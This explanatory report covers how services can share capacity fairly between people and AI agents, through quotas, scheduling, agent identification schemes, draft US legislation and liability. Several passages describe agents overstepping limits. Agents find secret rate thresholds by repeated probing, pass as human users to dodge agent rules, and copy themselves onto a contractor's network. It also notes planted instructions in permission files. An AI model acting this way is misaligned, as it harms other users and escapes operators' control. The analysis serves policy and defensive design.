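Duru gives each task one share and divides it among that task's sub-agents, so an agent can't gain capacity by starting more sub-agents for the same task. But Duru doesn't limit how many tasks one person starts. If ten people use a server and one of them starts eleven tasks while the rest start one each, that person gets 11 of the 20 shares, or 55%. Dividing capacity first by person and then by task would reduce that person's portion to 10% when everyone is busy.

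These schedulers manage processors that a model provider controls. A university can use the same ideas at its own proxy or database, but it can't reorder requests that a publisher receives directly.

### Reserved shares, priority and pricing

Operators sometimes want unequal shares. A library may want to serve readers at their desks before an overnight job, and a cloud provider may want to charge for speed. Lee and colleagues found that model providers already sell reserved capacity, priority processing, standard service, and discounted service for work that can wait.

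| Method | What it wastes | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved shares | Capacity its holder isn't using | Whoever holds a reservation |
| People before background jobs | Very little | People waiting for an answer |
| Pricing | Capacity that nobody will buy at the current price | Users with larger budgets |

Suppose a library's database can run 20 queries at once, and the library reserves 12 slots for people and eight for agents. At night, the 12 slots go unused while agents wait. Reserved shares are the surest protection for a hospital that must always get through, but they waste capacity if the hospital seldom uses them.

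Giving people priority avoids most of that waste, because agents can fill any place that people leave empty. A reader who arrives when agents hold all 20 places may still have to wait, since the database can't always interrupt a query. If each query takes three minutes and their start times were evenly spaced, one finishes every nine seconds, so the wait is short. It could approach three minutes if all the queries started together.

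Agents can starve under this rule. If readers fill all 20 places throughout the exam period, an overnight review may never finish. Reserving two places for background work would let the review make some progress and leave 18 for readers.

Priority also gives users a reason to mislabel their jobs, since anyone can claim that a person is waiting. Even honest users may find some jobs hard to label. A doctor who asks an agent to check a drug interaction is waiting for the answer, even though every query comes from the agent. Discounts for slower service help because they give users who can wait a reason to say so.

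Pricing encourages people to consider whether they need all 5,000 papers. But a drug company can outbid a student even when the student's work is more valuable. The provider also may not know what price will match demand to capacity, and could leave capacity unused by charging too much or bring back the queue by charging too little.

Ghodsi and colleagues considered a market in which users start with equal shares of every resource and then trade. In the example with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory, A ends up with 91% of the memory and B with 55% of the processors. The market uses the cluster more fully than dominant resource fairness does, but divides it less evenly. Users can also gain by lying. If B claims that each task needs 2 gigabytes instead of 1, B's share of the processors rises to 60%. B would gain nothing from the same lie under dominant resource fairness.

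A university could allocate searches with points instead of money, so that students would not have to compete against a department's research budget. If every reader received 1,000 points a month and night-time searches used half as many points, students would have a reason to run large jobs overnight. The night discount would make no sense for a fixed quota, though.

### Why restraint needs enforcement

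Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute give two reasons why voluntary restraint fails when users compete. They expect repeated competition to favour the agents that extract the most, whatever their principals intended. Agents that see others taking too much may also take more, which uses up the resource sooner.

Reid and colleagues argue this point in their report without measuring it, but game theory offers some support. *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) studies agents competing for resources that only one can use at a time, such as radio channels. If two agents choose the same channel, both fail. Under a courteous rule, each then backs off with a fixed probability, which soon spreads the agents across the channels.

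A selfish agent can take a channel by refusing to back off until the others give up. To prevent this, Danassis and Faltings add a quota, a punishment for exceeding it, and a monitor that records each successful use. With 40 agents and 10 channels, each agent could use a channel in one round out of four. They prove that an agent can then gain almost nothing by refusing to back off. The proof assumes that the monitor records every successful use and that the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating.

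The fishing and bar games with language models support the same conclusion, but the argument is weaker where users aren't rivals. Ten laboratories racing to publish on the same topic may each fear falling behind if they limit their agents, but the doctoral student gains nothing from keeping a hospital doctor out of a journal. On a campus, ignorance is likely to be a bigger problem than rivalry, so a good default might achieve much of what enforcement would.

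Reid and colleagues propose controls for services that several organisations share. Their agreement could require each organisation to build usage limits into its agents' permissions, or at least to tell the agents to preserve the resource. Requiring limits in the permissions is much stronger, since agents don't reliably follow such instructions. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the organisations could test their agents together in a simulation before giving them access.

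The service could also charge for use, set quotas or ration what is available. This is more dependable, because the service can refuse a request even if an operator has ignored the agreement. The service would also have to measure use, and without that record nobody can prove that an operator has broken the agreement.

Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as a last resort. These respond in stages when total use passes a threshold. They might slow requests at first and pause the whole system only if that fails. If one agent causes the overload and the breaker pauses everybody, it protects the resource but cuts off the other users, as when a publisher blocks an entire campus. Slowing the heaviest principals first would avoid this in most cases.

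### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can often share a resource without ruining it. She examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which communities had shared successfully for centuries. The systems that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and users who helped make those rules. Their communities monitored use, punished violations with penalties that rose in steps, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities respected the users' right to organise, and large systems had smaller ones nested within them.

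Reid and colleagues emphasise monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which software can handle well. A university proxy could warn a reader after 50 articles, slow the downloads after 100 and suspend that one account after 200. Journal platforms often skip the early steps and block a shared address, so one reader's first mistake can cut off everyone who uses it.

Nested limits fit Ostrom's last condition, since a department can divide its own share to suit its work. Her conditions about participation are harder to meet with software. Readers rarely help negotiate a publisher's download limit, and a student blocked at midnight usually has nobody to appeal to before morning.

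The users Ostrom studied also tended to be neighbours who expected to deal with each other for years, so a bad reputation hurt them. An agent can escape a bad reputation by restarting with a new key, so sanctions need to apply to the principal it acts for.

### Should the limits be secret?

Reid and colleagues say that the triggers of circuit breakers must be hidden from participants so that agents can't game them. People have gamed allocation rules in practice. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran programs that did nothing useful to reach the required level. At a cloud provider, users who found that one kind of job had a low quota ran those jobs in places meant for another kind.

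But hiding a limit also keeps honest users from obeying it, as with publishers' secret download thresholds. Ostrom's conditions are another reason for openness, since users can hardly help make rules or contest a penalty without knowing what the rules are.

The threshold may not stay secret either, particularly from software that can test it repeatedly. An agent can find a fixed threshold between 1 and 1,024 requests a minute in ten tests by halving the range each time, provided the service doesn't suspend it the first time it exceeds the threshold. Changing the threshold at random would make the search harder, but it would also make the service less predictable for honest users.

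A service has much less need to keep its allocation rule secret if knowing the rule gives nobody an advantage. Under max-min fairness among properly identified principals, D can know the exact formula and still get only 40 searches. Users at the search company could game the rule because it rewarded a number they could inflate.

A reasonable compromise is to publish everything an honest user needs to comply, including personal limits, reset times, the order of penalties and how to appeal. The service can keep secret the patterns it uses to detect stolen accounts or one user posing as many, because an honest user doesn't need to plan around them. Users don't need to know the exact threshold of a circuit breaker for total use, because they can't control the total, but they need a warning when total use is close to it and enough time to save their work.

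## How can a service tell whose agent is calling, and on what terms should it admit it?

A service can tell whose agent is calling only if the request carries something that belongs to one person, such as a login or a key. Even then, it may not know whether the person or the agent sent the request. Several proposals from 2026 would have agents identify themselves in return for access within published limits. This could let a service block one student without blocking the whole campus. But parts of the proposals rely on agents to describe themselves honestly, and an agent that inherits a reader's subscription may use far more than its price was set to cover.

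### What can a limit attach to?

A service counts each request under a label, such as a network address or a key. When many people share a label, a single agent can use up the allowance for all of them. A person who can get many labels also gets a separate allowance for their agents under each one.

| Label | Whom it lumps together | How one user can appear as several |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Everyone on a campus | Sending requests through many addresses |
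| Key | Everyone who shares the key | Getting more keys |
| User account | A person and all their agents | Opening more accounts |
| Signed agent identity | All customers of one agent company | Using several companies' agents |

Addresses can fail in both ways. A whole campus can look like one reader, while the bots at North Carolina's library looked like thousands.

Keys are only as reliable as the process for issuing them. If a database gives a key to anyone with an email address, one student can collect ten keys and ten allowances, which defeats even max-min fairness. The database can count all of one account's keys together, but then it has to make second accounts hard to open. University logins are hard to get more than one of, because the university checks who people are before they enrol or start work.

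A service can tell which company's agent is calling if the company digitally signs each request with a secret key. The service checks the signature against a matching public key, so nobody else can use the company's name without stealing the secret key. However, the signature doesn't identify the user. If a database allows a research tool 1,000 requests a minute and 10,000 people use the tool, one runaway job can use up the limit and lock out everyone else. Each request therefore also needs a label for the user.

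That label can be a code instead of a name. A university could give each reader one that stays the same from day to day, and the publisher could limit or block it without learning who the reader is. If the code changed with every session, the publisher couldn't count a reader's use over a day.

### When an agent works in its user's browser

An agent can work through a browser where its user is already logged in. Its requests then come from the user's IP address and account, so the website may treat them as the user's own. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that the spread of capable browser agents has undermined websites' ability to tell agents from people.

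Telling agents from people matters less for a quota than for a ban. A library that allows each account 200 articles a day doesn't need to know whether the reader or her agent downloaded them, because either way they count towards the 200. A rule that applies only to agents is much harder to enforce, since an agent can avoid it by not identifying itself. If agents get stricter limits than people, those that identify themselves get less access than those that pass for their users.

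### Should an agent inherit its user's subscription?

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites use graduated rate limits instead of blocking all agents. Its starting principle is that an agent should have the same access as the human it represents, "no more, no less". An agent should therefore be able to read any page that is free to the public, as well as anything covered by a subscription its user has paid for.

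Under the proposal, an agent would describe itself in five headers, which are short fields that accompany a web request.

| Header | What it declares | What the service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Identity | The agent and its version | The company's signature |
| Agent-Represents | An anonymous, logged-in or subscribed user | The user's status, if there is a token |
| Agent-Intent | A purpose, such as personal use or training | Very little |
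| Agent-Auth | A delegation token from the user | Whether the token is valid |
| Agent-Rate-Class | How much the agent expects to use | Actual use, by counting |

The delegation token passes the user's subscription access to the agent. The user logs in to the publisher's website and creates a token that names the agent, the permitted uses and an expiry date. The agent sends the token with each request, and the user can revoke it at any time. Since each token belongs to one subscriber, the publisher could suspend the student's token without affecting the doctor's access.

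On a campus, though, the student may have no account with the publisher, because the platform admits her based on the university's network address. The university would have to issue the token through its own login system. Otherwise, her agent's requests would still come from the shared address with nothing to identify her.

Each website would publish its terms in a file called agents.txt. In the sample from Bandara and colleagues, a personal agent may read 100,000 tokens a day without logging in, a subscriber's agent has no limit, and a crawler that collects training data needs a licence. They argue that the server can enforce these terms by applying the rule that matches each agent's declared purpose, whereas the older robots.txt relies on crawlers to obey its requests to stay away from certain pages. But the server can't check the declared purpose, so a training crawler that declares personal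 use gets the terms for personal use until its behaviour reveals what it is.

The free allowance has a similar weakness. If the user is anonymous, the website has to count the 100,000 tokens by something else, such as the network address. Everyone on a campus would then share one allowance, while someone with access to many addresses would get one for each.

### Testing the rule on a subscription priced for people

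An agent that inherits a subscription uses the service's capacity and the subscription's allowance. Bandara and colleagues say the inherited subscription is "not consumed or duplicated", but this is true only of the right to read. Publishers set the price of a subscription, and often its limits, by how much people can read.

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 subscribers who each open ten articles a day, for a total of 100,000. If 200 of them also have an agent that fetches 5,000 articles a night, the agents add a million. Those 200 subscribers pay 2% of the subscription income but account for about 91% of the articles served. A large publisher's servers might handle this load, but a small publisher's might not. A few agents could also use up a university's monthly allowance, even though every download falls within the access rights that the students passed on to them.

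The rule can mean two things. If the agent inherits only what its user could do in person, it has to keep to a human pace. A student who opened an article every six minutes for eight hours a day would open 80 a day, so an agent at that pace would need about nine weeks to get through 5,000. If the agent instead inherits the right to read at any speed, as the unlimited setting in the sample file allows, the price no longer reflects how much the service is used.

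A subscription could instead include a fixed allowance of agent use. Above it, the publisher could charge the price per million tokens that Bandara and colleagues already propose for paid content. Without such an allowance, the two tiers in the sample differ greatly. At 10,000 tokens per paper, the free agent can read ten papers a day and would need 500 days for the student's job, while the subscriber's agent could finish overnight.

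### A file of permitted actions and rates

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme without tokens or signatures, in which a website publishes a file called agent-permissions.json and agents read it before they act.

The file can allow or forbid particular actions on particular parts of a page, such as clicking a button or submitting a form. It can also attach conditions, for example limiting an agent to ten clicks on "Post" an hour or requiring a person's approval before it follows a link. The website can also cap simultaneous actions or restrict them to certain times of day. Guidelines in plain language cover conduct that such rules can't describe, such as not sending users direct messages. The file can also point agents to an API that does the same job as the web page.

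This would give the student's agent the most important information it lacks. A publisher that blocks anyone who makes more than 25 requests in five minutes could list a limit of 20 in the file, along with its text-mining API. The agent would have both before its first download, whereas the RateLimit headers arrive only with a reply.

The website cannot enforce the file, which Marro and colleagues call "non-enforceable by design". The agent's own software can enforce the rules on clicks, forms and rates by checking each action against the file before the browser carries it out. The plain-language guidelines go to the model as text, so the model may misread or ignore them. A hostile website could also plant instructions in these guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

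In the example of ten clicks an hour, it is unclear whether an agent's copies share the limit, so a developer would have to keep a single count for the whole job, as with a shared request budget.

Marro and colleagues expect many developers to comply because their agents would then be blocked less often. They compare this with robots.txt, which major search engines follow and many scrapers ignore. The comparison suggests that a manifest would work best for research tools and other agents that need continued access to the same websites. Marro and colleagues have written software to create and read the files, but they give no figures on how many websites or agents use them.

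### Signatures and payment per request

Bandara and colleagues compare signed agent requests to DKIM, the signatures that let mail servers check which domain sent an email. Agent companies would list their public keys in a registry. A signature makes impersonation much harder, but the sender can still behave badly, just as a signed email can still be spam. For quotas, signatures are mainly useful because they let a website keep a record of each company's conduct and lower the limits of one whose agents often cause trouble.

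Charging for each request gives a website more control. The designers of the web reserved a status code for this in 1992, 402 "Payment Required", but websites came to earn their money mainly from advertising and subscriptions. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has revived the idea as Pay per Crawl. As Marro and colleagues describe it, a website answers a recognised crawler with a demand for payment instead of the page. If the crawler proves its identity and agrees to pay, it gets the page, and a broker handles the payment.

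At 1 cent an article, the student's 5,000 papers would cost $50, and fetching each one three times would raise that to $150. Her research tool's developers would then have a reason to build a cache. But the charge applies only to software that the website recognises, so an agent that looks like a human reader gets the page on the same terms as a human reader.

| Proposal | What the service can enforce | What it can only request |
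|---|---|---|
| Headers and agents.txt | Valid tokens, and a limit on each token | An honest purpose |
| Permission manifest | Nothing through the file itself | Rates, permitted actions and conduct |
| Signed requests | That the named company's key signed the request | Good behaviour |
| Payment per request | No page without payment, for recognised software | That agents don't pass as readers |

It is hard to tell how many websites charge crawlers per request or how many agents sign their requests. Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and, according to Bandara and colleagues, carries over 16% of global internet traffic. Blocking is therefore widespread, but this doesn't show that many crawlers pay. Pattison and colleagues list other companies that sell access to publishers' content, including TollBit and RedPine, and report that Cloudflare has proposed its own way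 to recognise properly identified agents. They don't report either figure.

### Should websites be free to refuse agents?

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. They compare the agent to a browser, which people can choose without each website's permission. In return, agents should identify themselves, and websites should disclose what they block and why. If people may read a page anonymously, the agent could show that a user has authorised it without naming the user.

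A website could still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, provided that the restriction suited its purpose, did no more harm than good, and was needed because no milder measure would be enough. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, infrastructure costs, fraud and privacy as reasons, but not locking in customers or keeping out rivals. The website wouldn't have to wait for damage, since safety tests that revealed a credible danger would also count as evidence.

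North Carolina's library would probably pass this test, because its limit on filters targeted the behaviour that overloaded the catalogue. A publisher's block on a whole campus is harder to justify, because suspending one reader would be enough. But if the publisher sees only the shared address, it can't suspend one reader at 11 p.m. With better identification, it could no longer give that as a reason for blocking the whole campus.

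Publishers and platforms object first to the cost. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. That figure is anecdotal and would vary a lot with the task. The browser comparison is weak here because changing browsers doesn't multiply a reader's requests.

They also fear losing control of their content. Websites once let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent readers back. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every reader it sent, while OpenAI's fetched about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. These figures are for crawlers, not for agents working on one user's task, but a publisher that can't tell the two apart has reason to fear that admitting agents will also let in crawlers. Pattison and colleagues report that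 training crawlers generated up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025 on websites that use Cloudflare. They reply that a crawler without proper identification would remain blocked, which is convincing only if the identification is hard to fake.

Platforms also argue that they own their servers and don't have to help competitors. American competition law largely supports them, which is partly why Pattison and colleagues want new legislation. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, an early ruling suggested that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's.

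Agents can use up people's time as well as server capacity. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, and the volunteers who review changes banned it. One such agent is a nuisance, but hundreds could take up all the volunteers' time while barely affecting the servers. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles.

The burden of proof may be the hardest part of the proposal for libraries. Few of the institutions in the GLAM-E Lab's survey had tracked bots before the traffic overwhelmed them, so most would have struggled to document the harm in advance. A published limit per reader avoids most of this problem, because the library applies it equally to people and agents and doesn't have to accuse anyone. The case for proportionate restriction is therefore much stronger against bans on agents as such than against ordinary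 limits on volume.

### The AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to act for them on the same terms that apply to the users. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* presents such agents as a possible check on the platforms' power.

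Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill isn't law; it was still pending in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it, and it doesn't seem to have advanced since.

The draft deals with volume better than the sample agents.txt file does. An agent would get no more access than its user has, and a covered platform could set reasonable thresholds for how often and how much the agent requests, and charge a fee above them. Fees and limits would have to be proportional to the platform's cost, complexity and risk. The platform would have to publish them, so it could hardly keep its download threshold secret. An agent's provider could ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to review them.

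But one clause lets platforms limit *providers* that exceed expected usage. If a platform counts the requests of all a provider's customers together, a few heavy users could get the rest restricted. The draft also permits limits on each user's agent, which would avoid this.

Most of the services in the campus example would probably fall outside the draft bill. It covers only consumer-facing services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, which excludes university libraries and very likely most journal platforms. It also assumes that agents connect through a separate interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address an agent that controls its user's browser and acts as the user.

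The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a House text from Representative Laurel Lee's office dated 17 July, focuses on disclosure and defines a "stealth bot" as one that uses a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose. A disclosure rule could help a service tell agents apart, but an agent that identifies itself can still use up a quota.

### Who answers when a quota runs out?

Four parties could have prevented the lockout in the campus example. The student could have asked for fewer papers instead of every one. The company that operates her research tool could have set a shared limit for the twelve sub-agents the tool started. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to ask before a large download. The university could have limited her account at its proxy.

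Contracts mostly assign responsibility to whoever holds the licence or account. The publisher's contract is with the university, so the university loses access whoever was at fault, and then disciplines the student under its own rules. The tool's operator chose the download speed, but it usually has no contract with the publisher, so the publisher can't hold it to the licence. Consumer platforms also hold the account holder responsible, and their terms of service often forbid bots and shared passwords. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access through agents like OpenClaw.

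Even without a contract, an American service can sue for trespass if someone's software harms its computers. In 2000, a court barred an auction website from crawling eBay after its crawler had generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, Intel lost a case against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. A case against an agent that uses up an allowance without slowing the servers looks more like Intel's. The owner of the computers could bring the claim, but the reader who couldn't use them could not.

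*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law first has to connect each agent's actions to a human principal, a link it calls "thin" identity. In the paper's invented example, a man lets an agent improve his home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

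Arbel and colleagues want the law to hold the people most able to control an agent responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. In the campus case, the first candidate is the tool's operator, which could easily have capped the whole job. The university could have limited each account. The student could have asked for fewer papers, but she didn't know how her tool would fetch them or that the publisher had a threshold. The model's developer has the weakest connection to this harm, unless it also operates the tool.

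Thin identity is enough for most quotas, because a service needs only someone to charge or suspend. Arbel and colleagues believe the law will also need "thick" identity, which picks out each agent as a lasting unit with its own goals, so that penalties can deter the agent itself. They propose an "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by humans. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners. A service could count requests by certificate, but it would have to combine the counts for all A-corps with the same owner. Otherwise, one person could get more quota by creating more companies, just as they could by creating more API keys.

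Warner's bill also doesn't allocate losses among users, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The June draft requires a provider to take reasonable steps to keep its agents within their duties, and a pattern of violations counts against the provider. A user who runs her own agent is a provider under the draft and would have to register with the FTC.

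Those duties protect the agent's user, and an agent that fetches all 5,000 papers has served its user well. The draft doesn't give the hospital doctor a claim against the student or the tool's operator, and she has no contract with either. She can complain only to the university, which could have prevented the block by limiting each account but couldn't have known the publisher's threshold.
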